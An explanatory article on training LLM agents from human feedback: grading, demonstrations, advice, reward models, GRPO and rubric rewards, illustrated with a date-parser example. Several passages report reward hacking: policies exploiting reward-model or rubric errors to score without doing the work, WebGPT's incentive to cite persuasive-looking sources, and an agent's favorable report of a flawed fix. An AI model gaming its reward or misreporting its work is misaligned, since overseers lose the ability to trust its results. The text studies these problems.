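# Learning from Human Feedback in LLM Agents: Grading, Demonstrations, Advice and Self-Verification

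## In what ways can a person teach an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model working on a task with many steps. It calls tools, such as a web search or a command line, reads the results, and uses them to choose its next action. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines the term this way: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, some of the company's customers use the word only for systems that work on their own for long periods, while others apply it to far more tightly scripted software. In every case, a surrounding program called the scaffold sends the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls, and returns the results.

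A person can teach an LLM agent by grading its work, showing it how to do a task, or telling it what to change. The practice descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. In that early kind of training, each exercise ended once the chatbot had answered a single prompt. An agent takes many actions in an environment that it sees only in part and that changes as it acts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat this difference as the dividing line between agentic reinforcement learning and the earlier kind. One judgement from a person may therefore have to cover a long chain of an agent's decisions.

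### A short trajectory

Suppose a company's software reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the date parser. The agent opens the file and swaps the order of month and day in the code. It then runs a test that checks that 25/12/2026 is read as 25 December. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. The trajectory is the full record of this attempt, including every action and observation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, given what it has seen so far.

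Suppose the company also has an American office, whose files put the month first and go through the same parser. The parser used to read them correctly. After the edit, it rejects 12/25/2026 and, worse, reads 4 March as 3 April without raising an error.

The agent checked its work with only one test. Self-verification is the agent's own checking before it declares a task done, and here running every test in the project might have exposed the damage. It might also have missed it, if nobody had written a test for American dates. In that case the agent needed to know who else uses the parser, and nothing in the edited file mentions an American office. Asking a person for such a fact, or searching the environment for it, is information-seeking. Zhang and colleagues draw a related line between actions that acquire information and actions that modify the world, and this agent went almost straight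 to modifying. More self-criticism would not have made up for that. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model reviewing its own output cannot find an error that comes from a gap in its knowledge.

### Grades, demonstrations and advice

The engineer hears complaints from the American office and marks the job a failure. This is an outcome grade, a single mark for the whole trajectory based only on the finished result. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows the limitation with an arithmetic problem. A student model whose answer is marked wrong learns to avoid that attempt, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a mistake in the arithmetic. The grade provides the same amount of information however long the attempt is, which is a much bigger handicap for an agent that takes two hundred steps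 than for one that takes four.

She could instead give a step grade, a judgement of a single action or reasoning step (also called process supervision). For example, she might say that opening the file was right, the edit was wrong, and the test was sound but too narrow. In the common scheme that Lambert describes, each step is labelled correct, neutral or incorrect. He adds that a label concerns the step itself and not necessarily whether the agent is on the right path. Step grades locate the fault, but she has to judge every step, and the grades still don't include a correction.

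A reliable outcome grade takes as much work as checking the agent's result, even though recording it takes only one click. If the engineer reads the agent's favorable report, sees that the test passed and clicks "success", she approves both the faulty edit and the inadequate testing.

For a demonstration, she does the job herself with the same tools while the scaffold records her. She searches the code for everything that calls the parser, finds the American import, adds a setting for date order, runs all the tests, and only then reports. The agent can imitate every action in the record, so one demonstration gives it far more information than one mark. But a demonstration takes as much work as the task itself and requires a person who can do it. The record also leaves out her reasons, such as the experience that made her think of searching. It doesn't show how to recover from a mistake either,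 since she made none, and an agent that copies her will eventually make a mistake that puts it in a situation she never showed it.

Or she writes, "The American office uses this parser too. Check who calls a function before you change it." This is advice, meaning feedback in words on what went wrong or what to do. It supplies the missing fact and a rule for next time, which the agent would otherwise have to infer from many grades or several demonstrations. Typing it takes seconds, but finding out what went wrong takes skill and may take an hour. Advice lacks scope and method. The agent still has to work out whether to look up the callers before correcting a spelling mistake in a comment, and how to look them up. Tayal and colleagues observe that one instruction can stand for a long skill ("make coffee"), a subgoal or a single movement, and that more detailed wording does not reliably help.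 The words have to correspond to actions the agent can carry out, so advice depends more than a grade does on how well the agent understands language.

*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) divides human feedback differently, into instruction, correction and preference, with learning from demonstrations under instruction. It also notes a practical obstacle to using human feedback, which is that experts would have to monitor, evaluate and adjust the agent continually, and there are rarely enough of them. Much recent research therefore replaces the person with a test suite that grades the agent, a stronger model that produces demonstrations, or a second model that writes advice. The training may look identical, but if an agent improves with a model's advice, that doesn't show it would improve with an engineer's, which may be terser, vaguer or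 wrong in different ways.

### Where the lesson ends up

A lesson can affect an agent's later behaviour through the model's weights, its context or an external memory. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds to text. Training changes them, and the change applies to every later task.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the tokens (words or fragments of words) that go into the model when it generates text. The engineer's two sentences of advice become part of this context, so they take effect at once, without any training. They are lost when the session closes unless something saves them.

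An external memory may be just a file of notes that the scaffold keeps between tasks and copies into the context when a new task begins. A note about the American office would reach the next agent to work on the project, even if that agent runs on a different model. Tayal and colleagues distinguish memories that hold raw logs, general rules and reusable skills, and they warn that mistakes in a note carry over to later tasks. An outdated note can also mislead the agent, for instance if the American office changes its date format and nobody edits the file.

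The same feedback can take more than one of these routes. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, a coding agent writes a patch for a reported bug, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch, all within its context. Its developers later train the model on the successful and failed trajectories, so feedback that was temporarily in the context also changes the model's weights.

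Developers mostly use two training methods for this. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example text and adjusts its weights to make each piece of the text more likely given the pieces before it. When the examples are demonstrations, this is called behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task without an example to copy, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Lambert's toy example is a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns a sensible rule. People cannot score millions of attempts, so developers often train a reward model to predict the grade a person would give.

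Fine-tuning on another's work and reinforcement learning also differ in whose situations the agent learns from. Training data are on-policy when they come from situations that the agent's own actions led to. Thinking Machines Lab compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where you play your own games but learn only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster play superb moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. A coach who graded each of your own moves would combine the advantages of both. For the date parser, an on-policy lesson would start after the agent had swapped day and month, and teach it how to notice the error and recover.

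Advice is less closely tied to a single training method. The simplest way to use it is to put it in the agent's context or memory. Developers can also fine-tune the model on examples made from advice, each containing the original request, the criticism of a first attempt and the revised attempt.

### WebGPT, an early combination

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) combined demonstrations and grades in *WebGPT*, at OpenAI, a year before ChatGPT. They taught GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to answer open-ended questions by browsing the web. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step the model read a text summary of the browser's state and issued one command: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop. The summary was its only memory of what it had done. After it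 stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

GPT-3 did not know the format of the commands, so it needed demonstrations before it could produce anything to grade. Contractors produced 6,209 of them by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser, with nearly the same information and actions as the model. Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation to make the model much better than the contractors, so they also had contractors choose the better of two model-written answers to the same question, which yielded 21,548 comparisons. The team used about 16,000 of these to train the reward model and kept the rest for evaluation.

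A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. At those rates, the demonstrations took roughly 1,550 hours in total and the comparisons 3,600, so grading took far more time, because of the checking involved. In the full procedure, contractors rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and made an overall judgment, although most of these parts were optional in nine out of ten comparisons. Even so, two contractors agreed only 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one of them saw a tie.

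Training used almost none of this detail, only the final verdict of better, worse or equal. The team tried using some of the other ratings too, but this did not make the reward model significantly more accurate. The verdicts were strictly outcome grades, because contractors judged the answer and its references, not the searches that led to them.

The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did best when it wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Human raters preferred these answers to those of the same model trained with behaviour cloning alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Part of the difference may come from the extra attempts, which allow more searches and more chances to find a good page. The selection method left the agent's parameters as the demonstrations had set them, and human judgements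 shaped only the separate reward model. The cloned model was also a strong baseline, because careful tuning had already closed much of the gap that the team first saw between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit replies 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the 56%, because both sides cited sources and wrote in a similar style. They see it as a sign that the comparison data was essential, since a model that only imitated the demonstrators should not beat them, though they allow that it might by being more consistent. The result measures preference more than truth, because raters judged whether the references supported the claims without researching the facts themselves. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives a model an incentive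 to pick sources that raters will find convincing.

According to Lambert, training has since moved from about ten thousand mostly human-written examples to about a million mostly machine-made ones, then to large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and lately to on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model grades the student model's own attempts token by token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use this method.

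## How does a grade change what an agent does?

WebGPT's contractors only compared pairs of answers, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for any attempt the agent might make, including those no person has looked at. A reward model trained on the comparisons produces these scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. In Lambert's notation, for answers i and j with scores r:

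$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same request.

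To build the reward model, developers add a small layer to a language model so that it reads a request with an answer and outputs one number. They run it on both answers from a comparison and adjust its weights to reduce this loss, where σ is the S-shaped function on the right of the formula above:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31 and the adjustment to the scores is small. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment is nearly three times as strong. The reward model therefore learns mostly from the comparisons it gets wrong. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to avoid fitting the quirks of that set.

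The formula treats disagreement between graders as random. If 73 of 100 people prefer one answer, the best fit puts it one point ahead, whether the other 27 were careless or wanted something different. The resulting scores predict the judgments of a kind of average grader, including any mistake that most graders share.

### From scores to actions

Training now changes the policy so as to raise the average score that the reward model gives to the agent's attempts. A reward model is only reliable for the sort of attempts it was built from, though, and a policy that chases its scores without limit will find attempts that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

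$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here x is the task, y an attempt, π the policy in training and π_ref the starting model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π − log π_ref over the policy's own attempts. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours attempts that the starting model would rarely make. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

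Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the coding agent with the date parser initially searches for the parser's callers first 10% of the time and otherwise edits the file straight away. Searching earns 1 and not searching earns 0. The best policy searches 23% of the time with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. Lowering β lets the agent move further from its initial behavior, which also gives it more room to exploit errors in the reward model.

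The formula also multiplies each attempt's starting probability, so an attempt with a probability of zero stays at zero however good its grade would be. In practice, few attempts have a probability of exactly zero, but an agent that never happens to search for callers gets no grade for doing so. WebGPT's training began with demonstrations for the same reason.

### One update, worked through

Training moves towards this optimum in many small updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way of computing them. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage measures how far its grade lies above or below the average of the group:

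$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the coding agent attempts the date-parser task four times, and a hidden set of tests that includes American dates grades each attempt.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Grade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed that the date order depends on the folder, added a rule for that, ran no tests | 1 | +1.73 |
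| 2 | Searched for the callers, found the American import, began adding a setting, ran out of steps | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Swapped day and month, ran one test | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Swapped day and month, ran no tests | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. Every token the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens of attempt 1 more likely and those of the other three less likely. It skips tool results because the agent did not write them. GRPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its earlier value, moving it further in the same direction brings no more benefit. The same calculation includes the KL penalty.

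Attempt 1 was a lucky guess, yet every action in it becomes more likely, including the decision to run no tests. Attempt 2 contains the best work of the four, but its search for the callers gets the same −0.58 as the hasty work in attempt 4. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a trajectory were responsible for its result, and an outcome grade does not solve it.

If attempt 2 had been allowed a few more steps, the agent might have finished the setting, run all the tests and passed. The grades would then be 1, 1, 0, 0, and both passing attempts would get an advantage of +1, even though the agent checked its work in only one of them.

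Training over many attempts partly corrects this. An agent that looks up the callers should pass more often than one that guesses, so over thousands of tasks, searching receives more positive advantages than negative ones. A pointless habit receives about as many of each, and they cancel out. But luck takes many attempts to average out, and long trajectories need more because each grade covers more decisions. Outcome grades also reinforce testing only to the extent that it changes the result, so they give almost no encouragement to test on tasks the agent usually gets right the first time.

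When all four attempts fail, every grade equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing. When results are mixed, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare results, including lucky successes. One success in four attempts gets +1.73, but one success in sixteen gets +3.87. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division because it gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. He also sees a drawback to dropping it, since a lone success on a hard task may be the attempt most worth learning from.

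The length of an attempt also matters, because standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt before it averages over attempts. Each token of a long attempt therefore counts for less than each token of a short one, so a failure after two hundred steps pushes the agent away from each of its actions less than a failure after four.

### Grading the steps

Step grades address the credit problem because they apply to individual actions. The engineer could mark the search in attempt 2 as right and the guess in attempt 1 as unfounded, regardless of how either attempt ended. When GRPO uses step grades, an action's advantage is the sum of the normalized grades from that action onward. Two actions in the same attempt can then get different advantages, and an early mistake no longer lowers the advantage of a good action that follows it.

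Researchers first compared step and outcome grades in mathematics, where a step is a line of working. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that outcome grades were enough to get final answers right and needed fewer labels. Grading the steps, or using some approximation of step grades, helped get the working right as well. They concluded that outcome grades suit tasks with a reliable and complete check on the result. The engineer's date parser had no such check, because the only test the agent ran covered just one of the two formats in use.

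Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI on harder problems from the MATH dataset. People judged individual steps in solutions written by a model, and 800,000 of these judgements were released. They report that a reward model trained on step judgements picked correct solutions to 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, significantly outperforming reward models trained on outcomes. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage at about 8% and suggests a likely cause. The outcome labels came from a program that checked final answers, so a reward model trained on them learns to approve flawed working that reaches the right answer by luck.

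*Let's Verify Step by Step* used one fixed model at each scale to write all the solutions, and did not train that model on either kind of grade. The reward models only chose among its solutions. The study therefore shows which reward model chooses better. Although it is often cited as evidence that step grades train better models, it did not test whether a policy trained on them would reason better.

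### Step grades for agents

Few projects can collect 800,000 human judgements for each new kind of task. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), later work in mathematics replaced the human judges with a calculation. The model finishes a partial solution several times, and the grade depends on how often it reaches the right answer. There is a further reason to grade agents this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that an agent's single action, unlike a line of algebra, is often neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect, so it has to be judged by what happens afterwards. For example, opening an irrelevant file may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule it out.

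Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applied the idea to ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. A typical goal is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. No person graded anything; the game reports whether the agent reached the goal. The training runs in rounds of three stages:

1. The current agent plays about 10,000 games. For each action in each situation, Choudhury averages the final results of all the games in which the agent took that action there.
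2. A reward model learns to predict these averages, so that it can also score actions in situations that the games did not cover.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to favour actions with high predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting from the policy of the previous round.

For the date parser, suppose the agent searched for callers first in 20 attempts and passed 12, and edited first in 80 attempts and passed 16. Searching would get a step grade of 0.6 and editing 0.2, and the search in attempt 2 would still get 0.6 even though that attempt failed. This kind of grade measures how well this agent does after the step, so it can differ from an expert's opinion. An excellent move will score badly if the agent doesn't yet know how to follow it up. Grading this way also requires the same situation to come up repeatedly. Choudhury arranged this by having the agent play each game several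 times, which would be harder with a coding agent because its attempts soon diverge.

The agent was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, already trained on example games. Over three rounds, its success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1%, and the average number of actions per game fell from 14.9 to 12.7. When it proposed 16 actions at every turn and the reward model chose among them, it reached 91.0%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much larger models that worked from instructions alone, reached 65.7% and 76.1%. These comparisons show that a small model can gain a lot from practice in one kind of game, but they don't isolate the benefit of step grades, which would require training the same small model on outcome grades for the same number of games.

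Too much training against the reward model made the agent worse at its task. In one run, after 400 updates, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted step grades kept rising. The policy had learned to get high grades from the reward model in situations that the reward model's training data didn't cover. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several reward models on separate parts of the data, but all of their scores rose together. Retraining the reward model on fresh games at the start of each round helped. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that step grades from a learned model can be exploited in this way in mathematics too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* avoids learned graders where a program can check a step directly, for example by testing whether a tool's output has the declared form.

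### Rubrics as rewards

ALFWorld reports success by itself, but nothing equivalent exists for a market report or a museum guide. For work like that, an expert can write down what a good result must contain, an automated judge can go through the list, and the share of criteria met can serve as the reward. With weights w for importance and v equal to 1 for each criterion met and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

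$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture. Others are principles, such as clear organization. A language model often writes the rubric too. Lambert quotes one set of instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria per science question, with weights of 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. A training run may then use thousands of rubrics that no expert has read.

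Adding up weighted points is simple, but the weights may be wrong, and some criteria reveal more than others. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that the weights a teacher model assigns to a coding agent's rubric can overemphasize secondary behaviours. The paper's method refits the weights until the rubric ranks pairs of past attempts in the same order as their actual results. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a statistical approach from exams, which accounts for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They treat the pattern of criteria met as evidence of an answer's overall quality. On four sets of language tasks, a model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

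Scale, a company that sells training data, tested rubric rewards on an agent in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026). The company trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 3,000 tasks from its own dataset. In each task the agent had to use tools such as calendars, databases and customer records. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the record of tool calls and outputs and marked each rubric criterion as passed or failed. The reward was the fraction of essential criteria passed.

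On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks, the agent's coverage, which Dumitru and colleagues define as the share of criteria it addresses at all, rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The share of tasks on which it scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Before training, the agent often reached the step limit without declaring the task finished; afterwards, it usually stopped by itself. It also repeated fewer calls and more often got the details of a call right on the first try.

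The argument for the rubric follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. More than 85% of the attempts did not fully solve their task, so under an outcome grade most groups would have scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and given the agent nothing to learn from. If a rubric gives the same four attempts 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the agent can learn from a group in which it never succeeded. However, Dumitru and colleagues did not report a run with outcome grades alone. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, and they mention other adjustments that significantly affected the results, such as truncating long tool outputs. The gain is therefore evidence for the training setup as a whole, and it was reported by a company with an interest in the data.

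They also claim that partial credit teaches the model which tool calls were relevant. It does so only indirectly, because the judge's marks are combined into a single number and every action in the attempt still gets the same advantage. In a sample trajectory in the paper, the agent was asked for figures on billing complaints and customer feedback. It correctly identified the author of a comment on a support ticket. For the feedback figures, it searched a stock-market tool, chose an unrelated company and requested its price history twice. If that attempt scored above the rest of its group, training would encourage the stock-price requests along with the ticket search.

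*LegalEvolver* (2026) applies a rubric more directly to the agent's intermediate steps. The agent searches four legal databases and then predicts a court judgment. Its reward is a weighted sum of scores for whether the prediction is correct, whether the output has the required format, and how well the search queries meet the rubric. The rubric's criteria come from comparing pairs of attempts at the same case. The agent gets some reward for a good set of queries even when its prediction is wrong, but it gets nothing from the rubric if it never searches.

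Evidence from outside Scale is encouraging but mostly concerns written answers. Lambert regards rubric rewards as an established way to improve scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Yazdani and colleagues' 1.7-point difference is between two ways of using a rubric, so it doesn't show how much a rubric improves on training without one. A gain can also reflect one judge's preferences. *RuACT* (2026) addresses this by using different models as judges in training and evaluation, so a policy benefits less from learning the training judge's quirks. A policy can also exploit a rubric in other ways to score points without doing the work, and judges make errors.

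### Metrics from people's comments

Writing good criteria in advance is hard, and it's much easier to watch an agent and say what was good or bad. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, turns such comments into a rubric. Users of a collaborative agent provided comments on 197 trajectories. For the other tasks, five of the paper's authors watched the agent's steps and wrote one comment per trajectory, spending less than five minutes on each.

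A language model first splits each comment into aspects and links each aspect to something the agent did. For example, one user praised an agent for a consistent holiday itinerary but complained that it froze at the end, which gives one positive aspect and one negative. Another model then groups similar aspects into metrics. A complaint that a web agent never opened the menu for choosing an iPhone 14 or 15 goes into a general metric for using the right buttons and menus. Each metric has a definition and lists of good and bad examples. A judge model then marks each new trajectory as good, bad or not applicable on every metric.

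To test the metrics, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage, the share of points raised by people that match one of the judge's marks, and redundancy, the share of the judge's marks that match nothing a person said. Coverage reached 88% on two sets of web tasks but only 60% on a set of social role-plays, where the situations vary more. Coverage was less than five percentage points lower for comments that hadn't been used to create the metrics. High redundancy is harder to interpret, because someone who writes one short comment will leave out many true things.

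People who checked samples of the models' work agreed with about 95% of the links between comments and behaviour and 92% of the judge's marks. Nobody directly checked how aspects were grouped into metrics, because it would have taken too long. The metrics were often more specific than those experts had designed. An earlier analysis of web agents had a single category for getting stuck, while AutoLibra separated poor recovery from errors, redundant steps and wrong turns. AutoLibra works only from a text record of behaviour, so it missed failures to read images, which the earlier analysis had found in a quarter of cases.

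Zhu and colleagues then used the metrics to improve a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent that plays Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules. In each of three stages, people commented on 18 trajectories from 6 of the 40 tasks. The model then rewrote the agent's instructions to score better on the resulting metrics, so its weights never changed. Success across all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, even though the instructions were optimized for the metrics, not for success. The agent also learned skills such as accounting for the edge of the map when forming rules. In the third stage it began to overthink and performance dipped. The test compares the agent with its earlier versions, so it doesn't show how much the metrics added beyond what the agent might have gained from reading the raw comments.

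### Working out a hidden rubric

In all of these training methods, grades change the policy without the agent having to understand why one attempt scored higher than another. An agent that sees its scores can also reason about them. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), from the research company Fulcrum, tests how much an agent can infer this way. The agent writes instructions that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses to write poems. Claude Opus 4.6 scores each poem against a rubric that the agent never sees. Each score uses up part of a fixed budget, and at the end the agent submits its best instructions for a test on new topics. All the feedback comes from a model.

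Because the five rubrics differ in difficulty, results go on a common scale:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - \text{blind mean}}{\text{rubric-visible mean} - \text{blind mean}}$$

The blind mean is the average score of poems written without guidance, and the rubric-visible mean is the average score of poems written with the rubric visible. An agent that scores 0 has inferred nothing useful, and one that scores 1 does as well as if it had read the rubric. Scores above 1 are possible in principle.

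In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a budget of 1,000 scores and faced a rubric modelled on Milton's style, the hardest of the five. It began with broad comparisons, in which plain instructions to write skilfully scored 3.3, contemporary free verse 3.0 and a high Romantic style 4.1. It repeated tests to see how much the scores varied by chance, looked for features the best poems shared, and added them a few at a time until batches averaged around 6. Then it ran counter-tests, which scored between 3.4 and 5.2. Its final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics and closed 91% of the gap.

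The agent assigned credit by experiment. It changed one part of the instructions and checked whether the score moved, whereas GRPO relies on luck averaging out over many attempts. This approach suits poems because they are quick to produce and the rubrics give partial credit for each feature, so a single correct discovery shows up in the score. An engineer who grades a two-hour coding job as "failed" gives an agent far less information to experiment with, and she would not tolerate hundreds of trials.

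Performance generally improved with the budget, but Girit and colleagues found that by default the agents did not use all of it. In the Milton run, the batches add up to 478 of the 1,000 available scores. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 on small budgets, but it did not improve further at the largest budget, where it performed about as well as Opus 4.6.

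## What do demonstrations teach, and what do they leave out?

Fable 5 needed hundreds of scored attempts to work out what a hidden rubric rewarded. A demonstration saves an agent this search because it records actions that worked. Behaviour cloning trains the agent to predict the demonstrator's next action at each point in the demonstration.

### The behaviour-cloning loss

For an LLM agent, the loss adds up one term for every action in every demonstration:

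$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}\right)$$

Here x is the task, a_t the demonstrator's action at step t, o_t the tool result that followed it, T the number of steps and θ the agent's weights. If the agent gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 90%, that action adds 0.11 to the loss. At 10% it adds 2.30, so training changes the agent most where it gave the demonstrator's action the lowest probability. An action usually consists of many tokens, and the same calculation applies to each.

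The formula includes no grade, so the engineer's search for the parser's callers counts as much as an accidental click. Developers often discard demonstrations whose result fails a test, but every action in the remaining demonstrations still counts as right.

A demonstration also records only one action for each situation, even where several would have worked. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a car at a crossroads, where an imitator learns only that the expert turned right. If the teacher is a neural network, the student can instead learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities, such as 80% right and 20% left. The paper uses the term "knowledge distillation" only for training on these probabilities. Human demonstrators can provide only the actions they chose.

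### Recordings of people and of models

For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 demonstrations of computer work from students, crowd workers and annotation companies. A program on each person's own computer recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background. The tasks average 18.6 steps and cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. At about ten tasks an hour, the work took roughly 2,300 hours. The annotation cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task.

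A raw recording of one task can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so software first merges them into clicks, drags and typed text. It then pairs each action with a screenshot taken just before it. For clicks, Wang and colleagues use a screenshot from before the mouse started moving. Otherwise the pointer might already be on the correct button, and the agent could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

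A model trained to copy these pairs of screenshots and actions, from about 27,000 recordings, completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote out the reasoning behind each action and flagged mistaken or redundant steps, which training skipped. With this reasoning, and with changes to the screenshot history and the training mix, a model trained on the same number of recordings reached 18.5%. A much larger model, trained on more data, reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The people had not recorded their reasons, so the agent learned from human actions and a model's guesses at the thinking behind them.

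*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides about 55 hours of continuous video of experts performing about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, an average of about 20 seconds per task. The video shows the cursor's path and the screen's response between clicks, which a set of screenshots omits. Nayak and colleagues say their collection is more than 2.5 times the size of the largest earlier open one, whose 2 million screenshots would fill less than 20 hours of video. This comparison counts each screenshot as one video frame, but a screenshot taken once per action covers far more work than a thirtieth of a second of video. Nayak and colleagues leave the comparison between training on video and training on screenshots to future experiments.

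What an agent learns also depends on who gives the demonstrations. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) contains 40.4 hours and about 158,000 actions from sighted, blind and low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks. An agent trained only on demonstrations by sighted people pointing and clicking has no examples of how someone works without seeing the screen.

For programming, the demonstrator is usually a stronger model. The open collection SWE-smith includes 5,000 trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixes software bugs. Such records are easier to produce in bulk, but each follows the conventions of a particular model and scaffold. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe open resources for computer-use agents as still scattered and without a common standard. Their platform converts stored demonstrations into the training formats of 14 model families.

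### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned agent chooses a wrong action 1% of the time, independently at each step. Its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 200 steps it is 13%.

Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps in situations like those in its demonstrations. It would average half an error in a 50-step task if it stayed in such situations, but an error can take it somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, where the 1% rate doesn't apply. Researchers call this mismatch between training and deployment covariate shift.

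In the worst case, the agent gets every action wrong after its first error. The chance that it has erred by step t is at most tε, where ε is its error rate on the demonstrator's path. Adding this up over the task gives:

$$\text{expected wrong actions} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

In the worst case, an error rate of 1% per step leads to about 11 wrong actions in 50 steps and 37 in 100, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of wrong actions. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trace this quadratic growth to 2010 work by Ross and Bagnell.

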